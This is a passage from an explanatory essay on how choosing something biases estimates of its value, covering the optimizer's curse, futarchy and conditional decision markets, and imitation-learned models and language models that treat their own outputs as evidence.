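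*A Behavioral Model of Forecasting* (Tong and Feiler, 2017) offers an explanation. In its model, a forecaster imagines a few possible outcomes, usually fewer than seven, and treats their average as the true average. Each forecast is right on average, but the forecaster doesn't allow for how small the sample was, so the largest of several forecasts tends to be too high.

The mistake can be expensive when people act on the estimate. In *From Noise to Bias*, Feiler and Tong (2022) had people choose a product to launch, forecast demand for it and decide how much to produce. Under some conditions, choosing the product at random earned higher profits than letting people pick, because their forecasts for the products they picked were too high. A second person's independent forecast of the chosen product reduced the problem significantly, even when both people had the same information. This makes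 sense if the noise comes from how each person interprets the information, since the second person's errors didn't affect which product was chosen.

Feiler's advice is to "pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it." This works if the options are equally uncertain. But in the example with noise of 10 and 2, it would lead the manager to choose a project with an expected value of 2 over one with an expected value of 6.9.

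### Liking something more after choosing it

Psychologists have studied a different effect, in which people rate an option higher after choosing it and the rejected option lower. In the standard experiment, which dates from 1956, people rate items, choose between pairs of them, and rate them again. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items are usually further apart the second time.

Some of this spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change, a flaw that Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010. Suppose someone's true liking for two snacks is 62 and 58, but she rates both at 60 because of small errors. She chooses the first because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings average 62 and 58. Her choice was evidence of a preference that her first ratings did not show, much as the driver's hunch can contain information missing from q. Anyone who knew only her first ratings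 could rationally raise the estimate for the chosen snack after learning of her choice. That includes the snacker herself, if she had no better access to her tastes.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, report that many studies still find a spread after controlling for this artifact. They asked 178 people to choose between pairs of snacks, and had some of them rate both snacks while choosing. The ratings moved apart before people reported a choice, and partly moved back afterwards. The spread was associated with faster, more confident and more consistent choices. It could therefore reflect people working out what they like, in which case the thinking changes the ratings and the choice has no further effect on them.

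A less rational process can also begin before the decision. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs an introduction to a business venture, followed by four pieces of information that the researchers had written and pretested to favor neither accepting nor rejecting it. The entrepreneurs read the neutral information as support for whichever action they were leaning towards, which made them more confident, and the more confident they were, the more they distorted the next item. This is a form of double counting, since the early evidence creates a leaning that then affects how people read the later evidence. The finding also weakens one inference from the house-price studies, because overestimation that appears before a choice could still come from a bias towards the favorite.

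An experiment can isolate the effect of choosing only if the choices carry no information about the options. *How Does Choice Affect Beliefs?* (Hajdu and Krusper, 2024) describes such an experiment with 993 participants. In each of four rounds, participants saw two portfolios of imaginary firms and estimated the probability that each would pay off. Some participants chose a portfolio to own, and others received one at random. A report on which industry was stronger made it easy to see which portfolio was better, but not how likely either was to pay off.

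People tend to choose what they already think is better, so directly comparing chosen and rejected portfolios would prove little. Hajdu and Krusper paired the same middling portfolio sometimes with a worse one, so that most people chose it, and sometimes with a better one, so that most rejected it. They used the group that had no choice to remove the effect of the pairing itself, which was 5.1 percentage points.

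Choosing widened the gap in beliefs between owned and unowned portfolios by a further 5.1 points (standard error 1.9). Most of this came from the rejected portfolios, which people rated 4.1 points lower than did others who simply hadn't received them. Choosing a portfolio raised its rating by only about 1 point, and owning a portfolio without having chosen it had no significant effect. The choosers had no extra information, so nothing justified the additional gap.

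In another group, 143 participants knew they would have to choose but recorded their estimates first. The effect fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Hajdu and Krusper conclude that it disappears, which overstates the finding a little. These results use only the middling portfolios, a restriction that was not in the registered plan. A simpler analysis of all the portfolios still gives this group a significant effect of 3.9 points. Writing down the estimates before choosing probably helps, but it wouldn't protect the manager from the optimizer's curse, because her highest estimate is already too high when she writes it down.

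## A market on whether to fire a chief executive

The assistant who heard only which project the manager had picked could still learn something about it from her choice. Traders who bet on what will follow from a company's decision are in the same position. If they think the board knows things they don't, the prices they are willing to pay will reflect what they would learn from the decision.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such bets to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy. The newsletter of the betting site Manifold describes it in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. People would still vote on a goal, such as a measure of national welfare, but they would adopt the policies that bettors expected to score highest on it.

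Hanson's usual example is a smaller one, in which a company opens two markets in its own shares. Traders in one market bet on what a share will be worth if the board fires the chief executive, and traders in the other bet on its worth if the board keeps her. The board chooses the option with the higher price. The operator then cancels the bets on the other option and refunds them.

Let X be the value of a share if the board fires the chief executive, and Y its value if the board keeps her. A trader who pays p in the firing market gains X − p if the board fires, and nothing otherwise. Writing E for an average, her expected profit is:

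P(fires) × (E[X | fires] − p)

This is zero when p = E[X | fires], which is V(fire), so competition between traders should push the price to V(fire). But the board needs U(fire), which is E[X], the average value of a share if the board fires the chief executive for any reason or none. The price therefore differs from U(fire) by the lift. Hanson calls this distortion decision selection bias.

The 2015 essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of an election whose outcome has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. The probability of an attack is still 1/3 given that Clinton wins and 1/4 given that Bush wins, and bettors would set prices to match.

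### A board that knows both values

Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, imagines traders who know only that X and Y lie somewhere inside an oval on a graph, with every point equally likely. The board knows the exact point, and fires the chief executive if X is greater than Y. The prices are then:

Price of firing = E[X | X > Y]

Price of keeping = E[Y | Y > X]

So traders price each option as if it were the better one. Hanson places the oval so that firing the chief executive is better on average, but traders put a higher price on keeping the executive.

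We can calculate the lifts exactly if X and Y follow a joint normal distribution. Call their means m and n, their standard deviations s and r, and their covariance c. The difference X − Y then has mean d = m − n and variance t² = s² + r² − 2c. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ the area to the left of it. Learning that X − Y is positive raises its average by t × φ(d/t)/Φ(d/t). For each unit that X − Y rises, X rises by (s² − c)/t² on average. Multiplying the two gives the lift for firing, and the same steps give the lift for keeping:

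L(fire) = (s² − c)/t × φ(d/t)/Φ(d/t)

L(keep) = (r² − c)/t × φ(d/t)/Φ(−d/t)

If the means and variances match, both lifts are about 0.4t, so they cancel when the prices are compared. If only the variances match, the option that the board is less likely to take has the larger lift. The prices are then closer together than the means, but the option with the higher mean still has the higher price. The result was the same for the driver who recognized both roads equally well when the stakes were equal.

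Unequal variances can reverse the order. Suppose X and Y are independent:

| Option | Mean (U) | Standard deviation | Price (V) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 101 | 5 | 102.2 | 1.2 |
| Keep | 100 | 15 | 111.9 | 11.9 |

A share could easily be worth 80 or 120 if the chief executive stays, but a board that expected 80 would fire her. The market's price for a share if she stays therefore leaves out most of the bad cases. A share is always worth close to 101 if she is fired, so the board's choice affects that price much less. The price if she stays is almost 10 points higher, which makes keeping her look better, although firing her is better by 1 point on average.

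With these standard deviations, firing would have to be better by about 43 points for its price to be higher. If traders knew the value of firing exactly, keeping would always have the higher price, however bad it was on average, because the board would keep the chief executive only if the value of doing so was higher than that known value.

A lift can also be negative. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, the prices are 98.7 for firing and 112.4 for keeping. Both values rise and fall with the company's fortunes, but the value of keeping the chief executive varies more. The board therefore fires mostly when the company is in trouble, which makes firing evidence that the company is in trouble.

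A board that knew X and Y wouldn't need a market, because it could take the better option each time and its shares would be worth 106.8 on average. If it instead followed the prices, it would always keep the chief executive and average 100. The prices would also be wrong, because traders set them expecting the board to act on what it knows. Traders who expected the board to follow the market would pay 101 for shares if the chief executive is fired and 100 if the chief executive is kept. The prices are more likely to mislead an outsider, such as a shareholder who reads them as advice on how to vote, or a board that follows early prices when traders expected it to wait for more information.

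### How common the bias is

Hanson thinks the problem is rare. In his post *Decision Selection Bias*, he explains that he designed the oval as a worst case and shows many other shapes for which the problem doesn't arise. He says conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices leave out.

The formulas support him on this point. If the board has only partial knowledge of X and Y, we can replace them with its private estimates. The standard deviations then measure how far those estimates might be from what traders expect. If the board knows nothing that traders don't, both standard deviations are zero, and so are the lifts.

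However, the prices can be in the wrong order even when the board has only a little private information. If the standard deviations are 0.5 for firing and 1.5 for keeping, a tenth of the earlier figures, the prices are 101.1 and 101.8. How common the problem is depends on how often a board has much more private information about one option than the other, relative to the gap between them. That doesn't seem unusual when a board has worked with its chief executive for years and has barely met the possible replacements.

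Hanson's simplest remedies keep private information out of the decision. The company can let directors and other insiders trade, so that prices include what they know, or it can let the market decide directly. It can also announce when the decision will come and use prices from a short, known period just before it. He would pay traders more for information just before that period, so that they don't hold it back.

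### A test with two coins

The blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets give only conditional probabilities. In Dynomight's joking example, a market would give people a higher probability of being charming if they read Dynomight's blog, but reading it wouldn't make anyone charming. Dynomight later described a case in which the problem remains even if the market determines the decision, and the Manifold user Bolton Bailey turned that case into a real market.

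Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on any flip. Coin B is rigged to give the same result every time. Traders don't know which result, but there is a 59% chance that it is heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The organizer reveals which result coin B gives 24 hours before the markets close, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

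Coin A is slightly better before the reveal, but Dynomight predicted that people would pay far more for coin B. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. If it is the heads coin, they will win. The Manifold newsletter reports that coin B rose to about 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the price, but the gap remained, since a high price was fair for the contract people were trading.

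Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the price is biased and models it with a small chance, α, that the market chooses the wrong coin after the reveal. By Bayes' theorem, the price of B before the reveal should be:

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

If there are no mistakes, this is $1. A price of 90 cents corresponds to an α of about 14%. Contracts on A should cost 60 cents throughout, because nobody will learn anything more about A. So B has a lift of about 31 cents at a price of 90 cents, and A has none.

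The biased price did no harm in this market because traders knew what coin B was by the time it closed, so choosing the coin with the higher price was the right decision. Dynomight acknowledged this and described a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once. If it is 2, everyone learns what coin B is. Otherwise nothing happens.

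The market is now equally likely to close before the reveal or after it. If it closes before, the organizer flips B as long as B has the higher price. If it closes after, he flips B only if it is the heads coin. The fair price for B is therefore 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, which is above the price of A. Half the time, the market price leads the organizer to flip a 59% coin instead of a 60% one. The loss is tiny with these numbers, but B would still have the higher price if its chance of being the heads coin were as low as 43%.

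Hanson agrees that relying on these prices would be a mistake. He thinks both cases have the same avoidable fault, that information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market just before each time it could be made, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options. This should work as long as the organizer can identify those times and nothing relevant becomes known between the last trade and the decision.

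The Manifold newsletter objects that the coin market is artificial. Real decisions rarely come with exact odds or a scheduled announcement that will settle everything about one option. The newsletter compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which a republic has to guard against but doesn't discredit republics in general.

The newsletter also reports a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors between a user called Tumbles and the market. In each round, Tumbles secretly committed to a move. Traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played each of the three moves, and Manifold played the one with the highest price. It won 4–3. This is weak evidence for futarchy, since a player who chose at random would win such a match half the time.

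### Can better payouts solve the problem?

Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts can make traders bid their true beliefs. Suppose an organizer will flip a coin only if the final price of a contract reaches a threshold, and will otherwise refund all bets. The payout after a flip can depend in any way on what the trader paid, the final price and how the coin lands.

Suppose two traders agree that the price has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and that the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if it does. They also agree about everything else that might happen if the price reaches the threshold. One thinks that a flip would have had a 10% chance of heads if the price fell short, and the other thinks 40%. Their overall probabilities for heads are therefore 40% and 55%. But they disagree only about cases in which both get a refund, so every bet has the same expected payout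 for both, and no payout rule can lead one to bid 40 cents and the other 55.

This argument is sound for a single price, but a board only needs the better option to have the higher price. When the operator refunds bets on firing, the bets on keeping pay out, so the second market covers the cases the first leaves out.

The incentive to overbid also weakens near the threshold. Someone who pays 45 cents for a coin she thinks has a 40% chance of heads may be relying on better-informed traders to push the price higher. If her own bid takes the price over the threshold, she can't treat the crossing as a sign that they know something. Dynomight grants that a trader who knows she will be the last to bid should bid honestly. But earlier traders don't have this reason to bid honestly, and nobody can be sure of being last.

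### The Bronze Bull

Hanson's remedies are meant to ensure that the decision makers have no information that the prices lack. Another critique calls futarchy "parasitic" and argues that a market can create the bias by itself, even when the market makes the decision.

Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would slightly reduce national welfare. But suppose traders believe that the market will approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong. Approval is then good news about the economy, so people will pay more for bets on welfare that apply only if the market approves the bull.

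To put numbers on this, suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times. The market approves the bull with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad times, and the bull costs 1 unit of welfare. Approval raises the probability of good times to 0.7, and rejection lowers it to 0.3:

Price if approved = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 1 = 84

Price if rejected = 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65

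The bull is ahead by 19, although building it only does harm. Conversely, a market might reject a bailout that would help if approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

According to the critique, traders have a reason to sustain these beliefs, because someone with private news about the economy can put her money on the branch that her news makes more likely, instead of tying it up in both. The beliefs are also self-fulfilling (economists call this a sunspot equilibrium), since traders who expect approval in good times will bid up the approval price when they think times are good.

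If the bull is always ahead by 19 when the market closes, however, the market will approve it in bad times as well as good. Approval then gives no information about the economy, so the bull should fall behind by 1. The bias can last only if approval depends on information about the economy that the closing prices don't fully reveal. The critique's formal model assumes a correlation between approval and good times rather than deriving it from how traders would behave. Real prices may well leave out enough scattered information to produce some correlation, but the model doesn't show that this would usually happen or how strong the correlation would be.

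### Deciding at random

If a coin flip determines whether the chief executive is fired, the decision is not evidence about the economy or what the board knows. Randomizing is therefore the most direct remedy, but its effect depends on which bets the operator cancels.

Suppose a coin flip settles 5% of decisions and bets pay out after every decision, random or not. In the chief executive example, the price for firing falls only from 102.2 to about 102.1, and the price for keeping falls from 111.9 to about 111.3. About 90% of decisions would have to be random before firing had the higher price. For the Bronze Bull, randomizing 5% of decisions reduces its lead from 19 to 18, and 95% would have to be random to remove the lead. The critique is right that this kind of randomization does little when the bias is large.

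Hanson has suggested a less harmful version, in which a futarchy randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. Failing to make a good change usually does less damage than making a bad one. He says this should give good estimates of what happens if a proposal is not adopted, though the estimates of what happens if it is adopted could still be biased.

With a fully informed board, the price of keeping the chief executive depends heavily on which bets pay out. Suppose the board randomly keeps 5% of the chief executives it wanted to fire. If bets on keeping pay out whenever the chief executive is kept, the price of keeping falls only to 110.7. If they pay out only when she is kept at random, it falls to 89.2, which accurately estimates a share's value when the board wants to fire her but has to keep her. The price for firing is 102.2, so firing adds 13 points in the cases where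 the board would choose it. This doesn't tell an outsider which option is better on average.

A stronger method lets bets stand only when the decision is random. In Hanson's version, the decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide. Traders bet on what will happen in that case. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes cancelling the bets 99.9% of the time, when the decision maker can use the prices however she likes. In the remaining 0.1%, she chooses at random and the bets pay out. A trader in the firing market then gains or loses money only when the chief executive is fired at random, so the prices should be 101 and 100.

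Traders are hard to attract when their bets almost never count. The post suggests making the stakes a thousand times larger. A sponsor who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders would instead promise $10 million and buy insurance, for about $10,010, against having to pay it. Commenters replied that traders would still have to tie up money that could be earning interest. One suggested running a thousand markets at once and announcing that only one of them, chosen at random, would count. Traders could then use the same money in all of them.

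Traders might also manipulate the market. In the "parasitic" critique, a contractor bids up the price of giving it a government contract. Bets count only the 1% of the time that the choice is random, and otherwise the officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. The contractor therefore gets the contract through the inflated price 79% of the time, while its bets count only the 0.5% of the time that the random choice picks it. It could lose up to 158 times what the contract is worth to it each time its bets counted and still break even. The post responds that larger stakes also give other traders more to gain by correcting the price. That seems right if they can find the capital, but the critique argues that they may not.

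Randomization also deals with a problem that arises even if the board has no private information. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm, who found that a fully informed trader can sometimes profit by causing a worse option to win. Suppose the market prices firing at 105 and keeping at 95, and a trader knows that the true values are 105 and 103. If she only corrects the price of keeping, the board fires the chief executive and she gets a refund. But if she also pushes the price of firing down to 102, the board keeps the chief executive. Her bets on keeping then pay off, and the operator refunds her false bets against firing.

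*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the highest-priced option can fail to reward honest forecasts, but a partly random rule can reward them. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and payouts must be larger for the options less likely to be chosen. A forecaster can then expect to earn as much as if each market were separate, and has nothing to gain by trying to influence the decision.

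The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an option she expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying experts to forecast observable proxies for the consequences of each action. Their pay then doesn't depend on which action she takes, so she can always choose the option that looks best.

### Betting on tomorrow's price

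In January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a remedy in *Mantic Monday* that does not use randomization. His example is a pair of markets on economic growth after an election, one for each party. He adds two secondary markets, in which people bet on what the prices in the original pair will be on the day before the election.

In his example there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election. Growth is always 3 points higher under the Democrats, but an oil strike makes a Republican victory more likely.

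| | Probability | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win | Chance that Republicans win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 0.75 | 5% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Oil | 0.25 | 10% | 7% | 0.9 |

A Republican victory is evidence of oil, so the ordinary conditional prices are 5.31% for the Democrats and 3.88% for the Republicans. The gap is 1.44 points instead of 3. The lifts are −0.94 for the Democrats and +0.63 for the Republicans, and their weighted average is zero, as it was for Cheryl's.

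By the day before the election, everyone will know whether there is oil. The Democratic price will be 10% or 5%, and the Republican price will be 7% or 2%. Their weighted averages are 6.25% and 3.25%, which gives the correct gap of 3 points. The method works because both original markets have a price on that day, whoever wins, so the operator never has to cancel a secondary bet. In Bailey's coin market, bets on the closing prices should also have been at 59 cents for B and 60 cents for A.

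Hanson added a link to the proposal on January 30, 2026, commenting only that Alexander "thinks he has a solution". Voters arguably don't need the secondary markets, since they can look at the original ones the day before the election. The method is more useful to someone who has to act earlier, such as a party choosing its candidate.

Alexander acknowledges that it can't remove correlations with facts that bettors still don't know on the last day. In his example, the economy is improving and individual voters can tell that they are doing better, but the statistics don't show it yet. The fully informed board is a more serious case. The day before its decision, the board knows X and Y and the traders don't, so the prices are still 102.2 and 111.9. A secondary market would predict those figures correctly, and its prices would still favor keeping the chief executive.

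## A model that learned from an expert's choices

A fully informed board knows things that traders don't, so its decisions give them good evidence about which option is best. A machine-learning model trained on records of an expert's choices can learn the same kind of inference. The inference becomes a mistake when the model makes the choices itself, because its choices don't depend on what the expert knew.

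*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with a game called prize-or-frog. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found. She finds the prize in every record, but the records leave out what she knew beforehand.

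The model predicts the expert well. Before she acts, it gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once she opens box 1, it correctly predicts that she will find the prize there.

Now suppose the model plays the game without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random, using the probabilities it has learned. Whichever box it picks, it updates just as it did when the expert opened that box and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, but half the time it finds a frog.

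### The two updates

Let θ be the box that holds the prize and a the box that the player opens. For someone watching the expert, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(θ | a) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) / P(a)

If she opens box 1, the probability that it holds the prize is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

When the model chooses, its action is an intervention, which overrides the expert's reasons for opening that box. The chance of opening box 1 is then the same wherever the prize is, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out:

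P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 0.5

This update drops P(a | θ), the term that describes how the expert's choice depends on where the prize is. The probability of finding the prize is then 0.5 for either box.

The model can still learn from what it finds. If o is the content of the opened box, the two updates are as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

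Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. Under the lower formula, the prize is certain to be in box 2. The upper formula gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog, so the model has no way to interpret the result. Ortega and colleagues summarize the rule as "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

The rule depends on the causal structure, as it did for Cheryl and her bananas. If someone filled the boxes after the player chose and always put the prize in the chosen box, P(θ | do(a)) would be 1 and the model's confidence would be justified.

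The rule doesn't cover the driver with a hunch, because her turn depended on a map she had forgotten. The model's choice depends only on a random draw, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and an evidentialist who used the right conditional probabilities would also give each box 0.5. The error is applying the expert's record to a different chooser.

### A mistake that reinforces itself

In a game with many rounds, bad results might correct the model. Ortega and colleagues tested this with a simulated five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model imitates her for 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best.

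Each round changes the odds that the arm the model pulled, rather than a given other arm, is the best one. If the model treats its own pull as evidence, the pull multiplies these odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a failure to pay multiplies them by 1/3.

| Result of the pull | Pull treated as evidence | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 6 × 3 = 18 | 3 |
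| Doesn't pay out | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 1/3 |

A model that treats its pulls as evidence doubles its odds that an arm is the best one each time it pulls that arm, even when the arm pays nothing. In one of the three runs shown, this model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although it received only five payouts. In another run it also settled mostly on a wrong arm, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on in all three runs and was pulling the best one almost every time by the end.

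The size of the error depends on what else the model can observe. If its observations already reveal which arm is best, its own pulls can do little to distort its estimate.

### Adding a sure payment

In the single-round game, the error doesn't affect which box the model opens. If the prize is worth 1 and the frog 0, and the model calculates V from the expert's records, both boxes have a lift of 0.5, so the evidence cancels when the model compares them. The model is wrong to be certain of success, but it has no better box to open.

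Now add the option of taking a sure payment of 0.7 instead of opening a box. The payment is the same wherever the prize is, so it has no lift:

| Option | U | V, from the expert's records | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open box 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Open box 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take the payment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The model values opening a box at 1, so it turns down a payment of 0.7 to open a box worth 0.5. It would make the same mistake with any payment between 0.5 and 1, or between 0.5 and 0.8 if the expert were right only 80% of the time. Even when choosing any box is equally strong evidence for that box, the model still misjudges the boxes against the payment, because choosing the payment is no evidence of its value.

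The model also fails to check when it should. Suppose it can look inside the boxes before choosing, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Looking first is worth 0.9, far more than opening a box at random. But the model assigns a value of 1 to opening a box without looking, so it doesn't look.

The lifts for the two boxes average 0.5, which is how much the expert's knowledge improves her chance of finding the prize. The model's estimates wrongly assume that it has this knowledge too.

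### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts the expert's next action and then draws its action from that prediction. The expert, who can see where the prize is, reveals what she would have done, and training raises the probability the model gives to her action. The game then continues from the model's action, not hers. The model also learns to predict observations by comparing its predictions with what happens, which the researchers call factual teaching.

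This works because the model's actions during training don't depend on where the prize is. When the model opens box 1, the prize is there half the time, so the model learns to predict a 50% chance of finding it there.

The drawback is that the expert must be available throughout training, because recordings aren't enough. Suppose the expert opened box 2 in a recording and the model picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what happens next, and in a recording where she opened box 1, the prize would be in a different place. More recordings wouldn't help, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem. Later work adds assumptions about the hidden information. For example, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden factors that the expert can see from those she can't, then tries to infer what she would do if someone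 placed her in a given situation.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) say a model has an auto-suggestive delusion when it infers a hidden state from an action that is independent of that state. Their example is a trader who knows whether a stock will rise or fall. A model that learns only from the trader's orders and profits will predict a profit whether it buys or sells. They show that a model can also correct this error without an expert, by retraining on its own actions and their real outcomes.

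They tested the remedy on a small model in a game where a padlock opens when its 15 switches all match a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five are random in each game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that the padlock opens once a player has finished flipping the last switches. They then retrained it on games it had played.

The experiment measured delusion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they match. Before retraining, the model scored 1.3863, or ln 4, the same as a model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four. Afterwards it scored 0.1773, so it had become much better at predicting its success, but it was hardly better at opening padlocks. It found the right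 code 16.3% of the time before retraining and 17.1% afterwards.

A model can make a related error about its own later choices. In a card game from the same paper, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and all other sequences lose. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. When the model imitates the winning games, it starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always complete the three diamonds after starting with one. Starting with a diamond is therefore worth 1 to this model, but its value estimated from the random players' records is 0.25. The diamond has a lift of −0.75 and the heart has none, so self-evidence makes the model too cautious in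 this game.

### When correct beliefs aren't enough

Counterfactual teaching corrects the model's beliefs, but it might not make the model take the sure payment of 0.7. An expert who knows where the prize is never accepts the payment, so a model that imitates her never learns to accept it. It learns to open each box half the time, even if it correctly predicts that it will find a frog half the time. To choose correctly, it has to compare the predicted outcomes instead of copying the expert.

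The same difficulty arises in on-policy self-distillation, a recent method of training language models to reason. A student model attempts a problem, and its teacher is a copy of the same model that can also see extra information, such as a worked solution. The student learns from how the teacher would continue the student's attempts. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under a standard training objective, the best the student can do is match the teacher's average behavior over all the extra information consistent with what the student sees.

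On failed attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher, which had the extra information, recovered a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, cites earlier work showing that this kind of averaging can produce provably poor policies. According to the review, information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. The location of the prize would be an extreme case.

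### Do current language models make the error?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far, including what the model has written. The people who wrote its training data often knew things they didn't explain. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a paper's author is called Maxwell. Once the guess is in the text, the model may treat it as a statement by someone who knew the author's name.

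We can test whether a model treats its own choice as evidence by changing only whether it sees that choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then had a chance to change its answer, sometimes after advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the original was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. With no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden, with an average error of 0.001, and too high by 0.21 when the answer was shown.

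The model shouldn't have become more confident after seeing its answer, because that counts the same evidence twice. It had drawn the answer at random from its own probabilities, so the answer contained no information about the city beyond those probabilities.

The bias disappeared when the experimenters attributed the original answer to another model of similar size. But a model has more reason to be swayed by another model's answer than by its own, because the other model might know something it doesn't. Simple copying doesn't explain the bias, because the model changed the answer 74.5% of the time in an easy task where the experimenters had replaced its answer with a wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues also found the bias in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

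Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared models' confidence in the same answer when it was presented as their own and when it was part of the user's message. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, presented each of the four options in both ways, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, the models were 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points more confident in their "own" answers, depending on the measure of confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 7.6 to 22.2 points.

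Only one of the four options can be correct, but the models' confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. A total above 100% can be reasonable when each probability supposes that the option was chosen, as with the driver's two roads. Here, though, the researchers supplied all four answers, so the answers were interventions that should have left the models' probabilities unchanged, and the total should have been 100%.

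Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own answer because it would have given a different one if it weren't confident. This applies the argument from a good record to answers outside that record. To correct for this, they present the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is, which makes its confidence estimates considerably more accurate.

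A forced answer can also affect a model's answer to a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put either "Yes" or "No" in a model's own turn and measured the effect on its next answer. In one pair of questions, the first is whether chess is a sport and the second is whether it is mainly a hobby. The study covered 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions. The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token, so any difference in the second answer must have come from the first. Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single direction in each model's internal activations. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it.

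This experiment is weaker evidence of delusion because, in its main version, the model had to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. Its first answer then helps determine which adult it is playing, so it should take that answer into account to stay consistent. In the latitude task, the model has no such reason to use its first answer, because the answer has no effect on where the city is.

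### Recognizing one's own words

A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can distinguish them from other people's. Ortega and colleagues say it should treat a word it generated and the same word from a user as different symbols.

There is evidence that current training gives models some of this ability. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is high when many next tokens seem possible and low when the model is nearly sure of one. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own text than on text by the others. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned only to predict text, showed no such difference. In OLMo-3 32B, the effect appeared after training on example responses, but only in the assistant's turn. It spread to other text after training on preferences between responses, and grew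 further after reinforcement learning.

A model must recognize its own answer to discount it, but recognition can also lead it to give that answer extra weight, as the models in the confidence experiments seem to do. Retraining on real outcomes removes the delusion in Douglas and colleagues' proof, but chat models also train on people's preferences, which may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

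A model would also need to know how reliable its own choices are. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found, across nine evaluations, that models' descriptions of their own behavior mostly fit AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the descriptions more favorable but no more specific to the model, and the most advanced models showed no detectable improvement. A model that estimates its reliability from such a description is relying on the record of other assistants, much as the imitator in the box game relies on the expert's.

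### Agents that predict their own actions

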